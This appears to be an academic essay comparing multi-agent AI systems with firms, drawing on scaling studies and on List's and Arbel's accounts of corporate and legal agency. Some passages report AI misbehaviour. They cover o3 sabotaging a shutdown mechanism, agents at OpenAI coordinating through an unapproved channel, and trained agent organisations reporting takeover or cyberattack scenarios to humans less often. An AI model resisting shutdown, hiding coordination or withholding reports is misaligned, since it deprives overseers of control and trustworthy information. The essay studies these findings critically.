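Researchers who want to know how much a firm's conduct depends on its chief executive usually have to wait for one to retire or fall ill. In a multi-agent AI system, they can replace the members at any time by running the same orchestration with a different model. They can also keep the model and change the orchestration, whereas few companies would let researchers reorganize their staff.

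### One system, as its developer describes it

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a tool that answers questions by searching the web. A user might ask for the names of all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead instance of the company's model, Claude, plans the search and divides it among other instances, called subagents, usually three to five at a time. It gives each subagent an objective, a format for the answer, advice about tools and sources, and the limits of its task. The subagents search separately and send back condensed findings. The lead then decides whether to send out more subagents or stop. When it stops, another instance matches the report's claims to their sources before the report goes to the user.

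The lead agent saves its plan in an external memory because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Beyond 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the system cuts text off, possibly including the plan. Subagents can't consult one another, and the lead agent can't redirect them while they search. Anthropic mentions no step at which a person approves the plan or ends the search, though the company could switch the system off.

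The lead agent decides how to handle a particular question, but within a procedure that Anthropic's engineers wrote and kept correcting. An early version sent out 50 subagents for simple queries. In research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The engineers dealt with such problems mainly by rewriting the instructions, for example by telling the lead to use one instance for a simple fact and more than ten subagents for complex research. Some improvements came from the instances themselves. One tested a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrote its description, and later instances that used the new description finished their tasks in 40 percent less time.

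In an internal test with models from 2025, Anthropic's multi-agent system did 90.2 percent better than a single instance of its lead model. Anthropic gives little credit to how the agents were organised, saying that such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in scores, and Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. If token use is the whole explanation, a single instance allowed to use more tokens might do just as well.

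### The same model in different organisations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, kept the instructions, the tools and the total computing budget the same and varied the organisation. They compared a single instance with four multi-agent designs:

- separate instances, whose answers a program simply joins together
- peers, who debate until they agree
- an orchestrator, which assigns the work and checks it
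- a mixed design, with an orchestrator and some contact between the workers.

The study tested nine models on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. The models ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which newer models have since surpassed.

| Task | Success of one instance | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrator) | +57% (separate) |
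| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (separate) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% (separate) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (separate) | −19.2% (orchestrator) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (mixed) | −14.9% (separate) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (mixed) | −70.0% (separate) |

The last two columns show percentage changes relative to the single instance. The average change across all tasks and designs was −0.3 percent, so adding instances did not help in general. But with the same model, the choice of design could nearly double the success rate or cut it by more than two thirds.

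The logs show why. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single instance looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and finished in three steps. For the same task, the orchestrator had one worker research the recipe and another check the inventory, though the recipe took no time to find and all of them could see the inventory. Financial analysis is much easier to divide, because one worker can read the news about a company while another reads its official filings.

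The most reliable pattern was that coordination helped less when a single instance already did well. When a single instance succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, adding instances tended to make results worse. The individual figures for software and command-line work are much less certain, because each combination covered only 20 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

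In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five AI instances write reports on 43 gaming laptops from product data and customer reviews. The instances acted as researcher, analyst, writer, critic and manager, and ran on recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each team wrote every report twice, with the same models in the same roles and only one rule changed. In one version the manager could order a worker to redo its work, at most twice per report, and in the other it could only comment.

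A panel of five models, scoring from 1 to 5, rated reports from the team without orders slightly more useful than those from the team with orders, 4.72 against 4.62. The team with orders also used 51.5 percent more tokens. The two teams' first drafts, written before any orders, were about equally good on every measure of the text. When the manager sent a draft back, the writer typically kept nearly all of it and added qualifications such as "may" and "could". Two human readers compared 20 pairs of reports, but they disagreed too often to confirm that the unrevised ones were better.

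A worker instance that ignored the manager would have faced no penalty. The instances complied only because of how developers had trained them, whereas human employees may obey for their wages. A rule that makes human writers reconsider might therefore only make a model more cautious.

### Organisation or spending?

Kim and colleagues gave every design the same budget, but most claims for multi-agent systems come from comparisons in which the group spends more. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that on equal terms a single instance should normally do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single instance has in front of it, and M the messages that the members of a group make out of C and pass on. Information theory guarantees that

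I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing tells us about another. A summary can't contain more about the answer than the text it summarises, and it may leave something out.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence, using Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025. When each system had 500 tokens for reasoning, a single instance answered 39.0 percent of the questions correctly on average, a debating group 38.0 percent and a chain of workers 37.6 percent. With only 100 tokens, the groups did better than the single instance, but Tran and Kiela point out that no system could reason usefully on so little.

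The inequality assumes that one instance can hold all of C and use it well. Tran and Kiela accept that groups may catch up when the text is long or full of distractions. The assumption also fits Anthropic's system poorly, because its subagents may together find more pages than a single instance could read at once. So the argument is strong for a puzzle that fits on a page but much weaker for a large search.

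Zhan, Song and colleagues' *Agensh* (2026) at first seems to show the opposite. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rebuild five large programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. There was no orchestrator, so each instance chose its own tasks. All instances had the same instructions apart from their identification numbers.

| Number of instances | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% |
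| 8 | 20.7% |
| 32 | 26.5% |
| 128 | 28.8% |

On one of the programs, a document converter called pandoc, 1,024 instances passed 55.1 percent of the tests and a single instance 33.9 percent. Kim and colleagues had concluded that groups of more than three or four would run into trouble. In their data, the number of reasoning turns grew faster than the number of instances n, at roughly

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

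which gives about 69 turns for six instances and 157 for ten, compared with the 7.2 that a single instance actually took.

The two findings are compatible. Kim and colleagues fixed the total computation, so each extra instance left less for the others. Zhan and colleagues fixed the time and let the total computation grow with the group. Their experiment shows that an organisation can make use of a great deal of computation in six hours, but not that it uses each token more efficiently. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) suggests that efficiency peaks at a small group size. In its application-building tasks, token use per instance was lowest with about eight instances and rose in larger groups.

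Zhan and colleagues also did not compare their 128 cooperating instances with 128 working alone. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, made this comparison on a smaller scale, with a model they had trained to work in organisations of up to nine instances. When they let a single instance think until it had used as many tokens as the organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the organisation's advantage. Eight separate attempts, from which a selector picked one answer, reached similar average scores. The organisation's main benefit was speed. Zarov and colleagues estimate that it took about a third as long as the single instance and just over half as long as the separate attempts.

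Anthropic's modest explanation therefore seems mostly right about average scores. It doesn't cover Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, where groups did far better on an equal budget. There, some of the benefit may come from dividing the work and some from an orchestrator checking it. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of tax decisions, proposes separating these effects by including a design with an orchestrator and only one worker.

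### The same organisation with different models

In Zarov and colleagues' organisation, one AI instance acts as chief executive. It writes a plan, hires up to eight specialists, describes their roles and can dismiss them. The instances share files and a message board. They all run on the same model, Avalon-M1-Mini, so a "data engineer" differs from a "quantitative analyst" only in its instructions and what it has read since.

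During training, every instance received credit for the whole organisation's result, regardless of what it had contributed. After training, the model did better in an organisation than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 percentage points. Its score on a benchmark of olympiad proofs rose from 23.8 to 39.0 percent. Working in an organisation did not improve its results on coding benchmarks.

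Zarov and colleagues then ran two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, in the same organisation. Each did worse there than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Nemotron 3 Super was made from the same base model as Avalon-M1-Mini, so the difference between their results probably comes from their later training. An organisation that helps one model can hinder another. Similarly, the effect of the manager in Agachan and colleagues' study depended on how the writer responded to orders.

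The training also changed how the model organised itself. In software projects, the share of specialists hired to lead others rose from about 1 to 11 percent, and the share of runs in which instances reviewed one another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. The share of opening plans that divided a program into components fell from 71 to 36 percent, while plans with separate stages for building, testing and review became more common.

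The developers had supplied the means of hiring and the shared reward, but they had not prescribed these charts. A developer can thus shape an organisation by training the model that will write its rules. Outsiders rarely have such influence over a firm, since even a legislature that writes default rules for a board does not train the directors.

### Tracing failures to the design or the model

In "Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" (2025), Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan, Shuyi Yang and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure. Kim and colleagues, who built on this work, group them into poor specification of the task, misalignment between instances, and inadequate checking. According to Agachan and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues traced most breakdowns to specification and misalignment, and fewer to a lack of supervision.

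The classification suggests that the design is at fault, but can't establish this alone. For example, Anthropic's lead agent gave its subagents vague instructions, and they duplicated each other's search on the semiconductor shortage. This is a failure of specification, and better instructions solved it. But a better model might have asked what the vague instructions meant, or noticed that another subagent was probably doing the same search. To trace a failure to the design, one has to change the design, keep the same model and see whether the failure goes away.

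Kim and colleagues' data allow a comparison between a single instance and groups of instances for some kinds of error. A single instance failed to use facts it had already established in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases. Separate instances did so in 24.1 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent for instances with an orchestrator. Other errors could occur only in an organisation. Instances misread messages or interfered with each other in 1.8 percent of cases with an orchestrator and 12.4 percent with the mixed design, which had the most complicated rules.

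Kim and colleagues also report that separate instances amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that arises from failures of coordination, not the increase in wrong answers. The multi-agent designs failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single instance.

Performance also depends on which models the developer chooses, for the workers as well as the orchestrator. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web research, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three companies' model families. With Anthropic's models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator even beat an all-strong team. This makes it less likely that such systems are just one capable planner whose workers only carry out instructions, although the test covered only one kind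 of task.

### Coordination that the parts do not explain

A group can outperform its members without coordinating, as when eight people try a lock and one happens to find the combination. In "Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models" (2025), Christoph Riedl looked for coordination among instances of language models. Each instance chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The instances could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Weick and Gilfillan had given human groups a similar task.

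Riedl tested whether the members' choices taken together predicted what came next better than their separate choices did. This extra predictive power is called synergy. For example, if a staircase light has a switch at each end, you can work out whether the light is on from the positions of both switches, but not even partly from the position of one.

In Riedl's study, groups without special instructions showed synergy over time, but their members hardly adjusted to one another in ways that served the goal. When Riedl gave each instance a persona, the members settled into stable differences. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, those differences became complementary. A sentence or two from the experimenter therefore changed how cohesive the group was, as a job title did in Zucker's light experiment. But synergy can't be enough for agency, since the staircase light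 has it too.

In Zhan and colleagues' large groups, coordination developed further without such prompting. Two of the 128 instances working on pandoc agreed that whoever wrote a change would test it, and a colleague would then check it and merge it into the shared program. Other instances adopted this procedure and, after some failures, revised it so that the colleague handled the whole sequence. This resembles a routine in Nelson and Winter's sense, which other members take over and adapt. However, Zhan and colleagues' instructions already told every instance to claim tasks, exchange findings, check results and merge them. The examples also come from selected logs, and nobody measured how common such procedures were or whether they raised the score.

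Coordination can also develop where the developer doesn't want it. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents under test at OpenAI had coordinated in July through a channel that nobody had approved. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) interprets the result as a social order that its members produced and then treated as binding. Roles and projects outlasted the instances that began them, and some instances cited the group's expectations as reasons for their actions.

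Grinbaum does not claim that this was a group agent. He writes that the features he lists establish "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The group's membership kept changing, its boundaries were unclear, and it had no unified procedure for making decisions. He compares it to queues and markets, which also constrain the people in them. His cautious reading is probably right on this evidence. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI systems.

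Persistent roles are also harder to interpret in these systems than in a firm. A new chief executive who keeps the old policy is a different person who has taken it over, but an instance that replaces another of the same model may act like its predecessor just because the two had the same training. A handover of specific work, as happened here, is better evidence that something passed between them, because the new instance could not have known about that work from training.

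### What a score leaves out

Most of these experiments count correct answers, passed tests or tokens. An orchestrated system that gets 63 percent of its financial tasks right is better at them than a single instance that gets 35 percent, but we can't infer from these scores whether the system as a whole has a view of the company it is analysing. Each worker may have its own view, and the last instance to write may just report one of them.

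Researchers could test belief more directly by giving one worker evidence that a company's reported profits were false, then checking whether the final report and any later action took account of it. They could test aims by blocking the system's usual way of reaching its goal and seeing whether it found others. The causal-model test described earlier could then show whether the results match what a single decision-maker with one goal would do. Anthropic's research system offers little opportunity for these tests, since the user sets the question and the work ends with the report.

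Zarov and colleagues came closer by testing how their organisations behaved when something was wrong. Throughout training, the instances almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves. But in two of three scenarios, one about a takeover and one about a cyberattack, they became less likely to report the problem to a human. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but did not test this explanation. The result also cannot show whether the organisation had acquired a tendency of its own, because all the members ran on the same model and each might have kept quiet just as often working alone.

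## Do accounts of corporate agency apply to multi-agent AI systems?

Firms and multi-agent AI systems both divide a task among members, combine what the members find and act on the result. If this kind of organisation can make a firm an agent, it might do the same for an AI system. List compared firms with AI systems in detail in 2021, before today's language-model systems existed, so most of his examples are things like driverless cars, drones and trading programs.

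### Firms as artificial agents

On List's view, whether something is an agent depends on how it works, not what it is made of. An agent's "hardware" can therefore be biological, electronic or social, and a firm is a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is people.

He argues that firms really are agents because social scientists cannot explain what some organisations do without attributing goals to them. He holds that if we need to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same sort of reason.

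This argument is harder to apply to a multi-agent AI system as a whole. Suppose a system that buys flour stops ordering from a mill after two late deliveries. Nobody could explain this from the billions of numbers that make up the model, so it is natural to say that the system judged the mill unreliable. But one instance may have made that judgment and told the others what to do. Sceptics make the same point about firms and their managers. List's argument supports treating the whole system as an agent only if something remains unexplained once we know what each instance believes and is trying to do.

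List also notes that people make up a firm, whereas they usually only design and deploy an AI system. For firms, the impossibility theorem helps to show that a group's view can differ from its members' views. List has no such theorem for AI systems and thinks he doesn't need one, because an AI system's views don't consist of any human's views.

A multi-agent system is closer to a firm in this respect, since its views do depend on those of its instances. Three instances might judge whether a mill is reliable, whether its price is acceptable, and whether to buy from it. If a program adopts the majority answer to each question, the system can contradict itself as the three directors did about repairing the plant. The theorem does not require the members to be human. The developer, like a company's founders, may therefore have to decide which judgments take priority.

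The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) had earlier made the comparison in the other direction, describing corporations as artificial agents that already take part in human society in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. He used a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. This definition is so broad that Pettit's sunflower would probably meet it, so it is unsurprising that corporations do too.

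His better evidence is that Apple got rid of Steve Jobs in 1985, which would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. A tiny corporation, by contrast, has no agency distinguishable from its creators'. An AI system with a fixed planner is more like the tiny corporation, because its workers cannot replace a planner that does badly.

List's main concern is who is responsible when such agents do harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. List thinks AI systems could leave similar gaps, because a system might do serious damage even though its developers, owners and operators were all careful. He admits that wanting to fill such a gap doesn't show that the system is responsible,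 since nobody is to blame for the damage a hurricane does either.

He concludes that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can respond to moral reasons or if people accept full responsibility for them. He also suggests strict liability, under which a system's owner or operator pays for the harm it does even when they are not at fault. He would treat AI systems like firms, which means they could have legal personality and limited rights if this served people, or other beings that matter for their own sake. In 2021 he suspected that giving AI systems this status would not yet serve them.

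### A purchasing firm and a purchasing system

Suppose a chain of bakeries needs flour. It can hire an incorporated purchasing firm with a board and a dozen buyers. Or it can use an AI system in which a planner directs three workers: one looks for mills, one compares prices, and one checks delivery records. A software developer wrote the code that coordinates them, and a manager at the chain types in what it needs.

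| What outsiders do | Purchasing firm | Purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Create it | Founders register it under a statute that serves companies of every kind | The developer chooses a model and writes the roles for this kind of work |
| Maintain it | The state runs the register and the courts | Somebody pays for computing and keeps the model available |
| Give it aims | The law sets broad limits, within which the board chooses | The developer's instructions and the manager's request set the task |
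| Override it | A court or regulator can intervene on legal grounds | The developer can rewrite or stop it at any time, for any reason |

How a multi-agent AI system originated seems to matter no more than it did for firms. Its upkeep differs from a firm's mainly in how quickly losing it takes effect. The roofing crew kept working after their company was no longer on the register, but the purchasing system stops as soon as nobody pays for its computing.

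The firm has much more control over its aims than the AI system does. The firm's board could decide that flour is no longer profitable and start buying ovens instead. If the firm's articles forbade this, the shareholders could amend them, which in England takes a three-quarters majority. The AI system can look for another mill when one proves unreliable, but it cannot decide to switch from flour to ovens.

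The purchasing system got its aim from someone else, but that alone does not rule it out as an agent, since the bottle-righting robot did too. However, the robot keeps its aim from one bottle to the next, whereas the purchasing system may not keep its aim once the order goes through. A system that kept the bakeries in stock all year, and bought early when it detected a drought, would be a much stronger candidate for agency than one that started afresh with each request.

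The instructions also don't fully determine what an AI system pursues. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that its goals result from training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and stored memories, and that no person fully controls the combination. A system told to find the cheapest flour might keep choosing famous mills because of something in its training, and its aim would then differ from what anyone intended. But this kind of independence differs from the board's. The directors can discuss whether flour is still worth buying and vote to stop, while the system may have no procedure for reconsidering its preference for famous mills.

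Some corporations are in nearly the same position as an AI system whose developer can override it. Yet the developer's power to override the system seems to be the strongest reason for denying that it is an agent, since it would be odd to credit the system with decisions of its own if someone else could change any of them in a few minutes.

### The wholly owned subsidiary

Suppose a food group buys all the shares in the purchasing firm. The group can now replace the directors and rewrite the articles. It can tell the firm to buy only flour, and only for the group's bakeries. It can also close the firm down, provided the firm's debts are paid. The firm has lost most of the independence that distinguished it from the AI system.

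Whether the firm is still an agent depends on how the group uses this power. Head office might set a yearly budget and leave the buying to the firm's staff, who hold the same meetings and respond to bad harvests as they did before. It would then be strange to say the firm stopped being an agent when its shares changed hands. But if head office dictates every order, the firm fails Pettit's second condition.

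If a developer's power to set an AI system's aims and end its existence disqualifies the system from being an agent, then a parent company's similar power disqualifies its subsidiary, even if the parent leaves the subsidiary alone. Many corporations would then fail to be agents, because large businesses commonly run much of their work through wholly owned subsidiaries. If such a subsidiary is an agent, that power alone cannot disqualify an AI system.

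Parts of an agent can be agents too. A director, for example, is still an agent when she sits on a board. One could plausibly reply that the real agent is the whole food group and that the subsidiary is only a part of it, but this would not rule out the subsidiary being an agent as well. The purchasing system might similarly be part of the bakery business, as a purchasing department would be, and still be an agent.

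One weakness of the comparison with a subsidiary is that nobody owes an AI system the duties of a director. In English law, a subsidiary's directors owe their duties to the subsidiary and must exercise independent judgment. They must also consider its creditors when it is close to insolvency. The group can dismiss a director who refuses a harmful order, but it first has to deal with someone who has a legal reason to refuse.

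The developer can also control more than the parent company can. Head office can order a buyer to use a certain mill, but it can't make her believe that the mill is cheap. A developer may be able to give an AI system that belief by retraining the model or adding a sentence to its instructions. If the developer did so every day, the system's judgments would follow the developer's wishes rather than the evidence, so the system would fail Pettit's first condition. The system can still meet the condition during a month in which the developer leaves it alone.

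### When the members are copies of one model

The people in a firm have interests of their own. An employee may want a pay rise, refuse to sign a false invoice or leave for a competitor. By contrast, the instances in a multi-agent AI system may all be copies of one model, and perhaps none has interests beyond its task.

Neither List's definition of an agent nor Pettit's two conditions require the members of a group to have interests. Pettit's comparison with cells also suggests that they don't need to. An AI system could therefore be an agent even if its instances had no interests.

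But if the members are copies of one model, it is harder to show that the system is an agent in addition to the model. Four instances that read the same delivery records will probably agree about the mill, so attributing the judgment to the system adds little to attributing it to the model. Strudler made a similar objection to treating Volkswagen as an agent in addition to its managers. The case for a separate agent is stronger if the instances have seen different information. A worker that has seen only prices and a worker that has seen only delivery records may each favour a mill that the system as a whole rejects.

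It is also unclear whether copies share their goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two instances of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. They might cooperate, or they might compete for the same budget. Two instances with the same instructions could also compete, if each has the goal of being the one that helps the user and places no value on the other's help.

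Arbel and colleagues infer from limited evidence that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. They cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model often sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. It resisted less when the prompt used "the machine" instead of "yourself" for what would be shut down, and some models resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. This evidence is weak, because a few words in a prompt can change a model's behaviour for many reasons.

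The nature of the members matters more for blame than for agency. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argues that a corporation's acts always originate in its members, who have conscious minds, and that the corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. If he is right, an AI system is probably a weaker candidate for blame than a firm, because it may contain no conscious mind. But Velasquez requires more than Pettit does for agency, since Pettit counts the bottle-righting robot as an agent even though it has no conscious mind.

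Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, asks what will happen when companies such as Boeing have both people and AI systems as members. He thinks a company can understand that it has acted wrongly because its human members can, but notes that many philosophers think current AI systems can't. He concludes that a mixed group is to blame for an action only if people play an appropriate part in bringing it about. Suppose an AI purchasing system for a group of bakeries bought flour from a mill that used forced labour, and nobody at the bakeries had any part in the choice. On this account, the purchase might not be blameworthy, however bad it was.

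Storrs-Fox argues that the human members may not form an agent of their own, just as a company's left-handed employees do not, so blaming them as a group may not avoid the problem.

List considers a similar objection and answers that what matters is whether the group as a whole can respond to moral reasons, by whatever means. This seems right in principle, but someone would still have to show that a particular system can do this, and a record of refusing certain requests isn't enough. For example, a firm may never bribe anyone simply because its accounting program blocks the payments, rather than because it responds to moral reasons.

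### What the law allows

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, uses "legal agency" to mean the ability to create or change legal rights and duties by acting. A newborn baby is a legal person and can own a house, but can't sell it because the baby doesn't yet have legal agency. Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency, so that one can ask whether an AI system might have legal agency without assuming that it is a moral agent. Kuipers had similarly suggested calling corporations "legal agents", because "legal person" wrongly suggests that they are like people.

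Fourie classifies agency as legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human. The corporation is a conventional case of collective, legal, non-human agency. A single AI system with legal agency would be an individual case, and Fourie classes both AI systems and animals of this kind as controversial.

It is conventional to classify corporations as group agents only because statutes and centuries of practice support doing so. Multi-agent AI systems have no such support, though they seem to belong in the same category because they are also collective and not human.

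Legislators have mostly rejected legal personality for AI systems. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" that would make the most sophisticated robots responsible for repairing any damage they caused. Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. The European Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that rule out personhood for AI. No major legal system appears to treat an AI system as a legal person in its own right.

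A company run by software is a different case, because the company is already a legal person. Delaware requires all of a corporation's directors to be human, and English law requires at least one human director. But a human director could approve whatever a program recommends, much as the professional director signed whatever the owner of the London flat sent him.

American limited liability companies are more flexible, because their members can write most of the rules. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that someone could set up such a company as its only member, have it agree to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraw. The program would then control a legal person, though it would not be a legal person itself. This probably would not work everywhere, because many state statutes dissolve a company that has no members for some time. The founder could probably avoid this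 by remaining a member and doing nothing.

Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, argued in "Algorithmic Entities" (2018) for banning businesses run by algorithms. According to Arbel and colleagues, he thought such businesses would be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues instead want the law to provide a special kind of company for AI systems to run.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets an AI system improve his home internet connection. The system makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some small, cheap models. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can find out which AI system approved the connection.

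The story raises two problems. The law needs to connect what an AI system does to some human being, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identification. They also want to sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give each unit a reason to behave well. They argue that this "thick" identification is necessary because owners cannot watch everything their systems do. A supermarket cannot watch every employee either, so the law punishes an employee who attacks a customer, whether or not it also holds the supermarket liable.

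Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would work as follows:

1. An A-corp is a legal person with human owners, whose names are on record.
2. The owners give an AI manager a secret digital key. Whoever has the key can spend the A-corp's money or sign its contracts.
3. The manager can give other AI systems more limited permissions. One might be able to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
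4. Banks and suppliers check the permission before they deal with an AI system. If it is valid, the act is the A-corp's, and the A-corp cannot plead that the system exceeded its authority.
5. If the A-corp does harm, the victims can take its assets. The owners have limited liability, though a court can make them pay more if, for example, they gave it too little money or used it for fraud.

This would make it much easier to find out whom to sue. It is in effect an attribution rule that a computer can apply. But it covers only what a company does, and courts also have to decide what it knew. In *Meridian*, for example, a digital key would not have settled whose knowledge counted as the company's.

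Arbel and colleagues also claim, more boldly, that A-corps would *become* agents. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp would hold both. Its manager would therefore give broad permissions only to systems that share its goals. If the manager chose badly, the A-corp would spend its money on somebody else's projects and eventually run out. The surviving A-corps should therefore be the ones that pursue a coherent set of goals.

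This argument is better than the claim that registration creates an agent. In this argument, the legal shell is a scaffold that gives AI systems a boundary and shared resources, as the patches did for the cells in Bourrat's model. However, this is a prediction about how AI systems would respond, and Arbel and colleagues do not test it.

The incentives would work only on a manager that already had fairly stable goals before it got the key. A purchasing system that has to find flour by Friday has little reason to protect next year's capital, unless its training or instructions give it one. The A-corp might then help an existing agent recruit and control others without creating a new agent. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals generally to match those of its top managers. The agent might therefore be the managers alone, just as the agent in the Chicago gang may have been the leader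 alone.

Selection also works through failure, and an A-corp that lets in a reckless system may injure outsiders before it runs out of money, then have nothing left to pay them. Survival does not prove coherence either, since an A-corp with a generous owner could last for years while its instances worked against one another.

The threat of liability also might not deter two A-corps run by copies of the same model. Arbel and colleagues say that their scheme works whether or not copies care about one another, provided that the copies are inside the same A-corp. But suppose the copies run separate A-corps, and each is satisfied as long as either A-corp succeeds. One A-corp could then break the law to help the other and accept the loss of its own assets, because the law would treat them as two agents when they were really one. Parent companies can use subsidiaries in a similar way, which is one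 reason courts sometimes hold a parent liable for a subsidiary's debts.

When first registered, an A-corp would be only a legal entity that can be held liable, like an unused shelf company. It might later contain an agent, or help one to form, if the AI systems running it had lasting goals and could lose something they needed. We would have to study the A-corp's behavior to find out whether this had happened, as with any other company.

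### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the assumption made so far that a system either has the features of an agent or lacks them. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things in social life, not a property of an individual system, and that whether something counts as an agent can change with the observer or the legal setting.

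Timaite and Castelle use an account of agency with two sides, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent and can regard it as having rights and duties. They examined six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research and found that all six covered control and design, but only one included any part of accountability.

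Timaite and Castelle suggest asking people who use AI "agents" whether they would blame the system for a failure, whether they think it can truly answer for what it does, and whether they would give it a present and expect one in return. They think that if these questions sound absurd, the system isn't yet an agent in the sense that matters socially.

On this view, the purchasing firm has a much better claim than the purchasing system. An unpaid miller complains to the firm, expects an explanation and may refuse to trade with it again. If the AI system placed the order, he will probably complain to the bakeries instead. Pettit could accept this contrast, since it fits his claim that firms are conversable.

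Accountability and agency can exist separately. A shelf company can owe a filing fee even if nobody works for it, and a cat hunting on an uninhabited island is an agent even though nobody treats it as one. List counts our success in interpreting something as an agent as evidence that it is one, but denies that this success is what makes it an agent. His view better explains how people can wrongly attribute agency, as they would if they thought the triangles in Heider and Simmel's film really had intentions.

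Timaite and Castelle are more convincing about how researchers gather evidence. In some experiments, researchers tell a model that it wants to achieve something and then report that it deceived people to achieve it. Timaite and Castelle object that such instructions already treat the model as an agent before the experiment begins. The same objection applies to a purchasing system that buys flour because it was instructed to. It would be better evidence of agency if the system dealt sensibly with a flood, a strike or a forged delivery record that nobody had mentioned to it.

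They also warn of "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability by blaming its AI agent. If the purchasing system orders ten times too much flour, the company that sells it has an obvious interest in calling it an agent. In response to a similar worry, List argues that giving AI systems legal personality would no more excuse the people behind them than a company's legal personality excuses its directors. That may be true of blame, but compensation is harder to secure. If an A-corp has limited liability and little money, its victims may get nothing even if everyone agrees that its owners behaved badly.

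The law can avoid this result without denying that AI systems are agents. A lorry driver is an agent, and if he negligently hits a cyclist while making deliveries, his employer normally has to pay.
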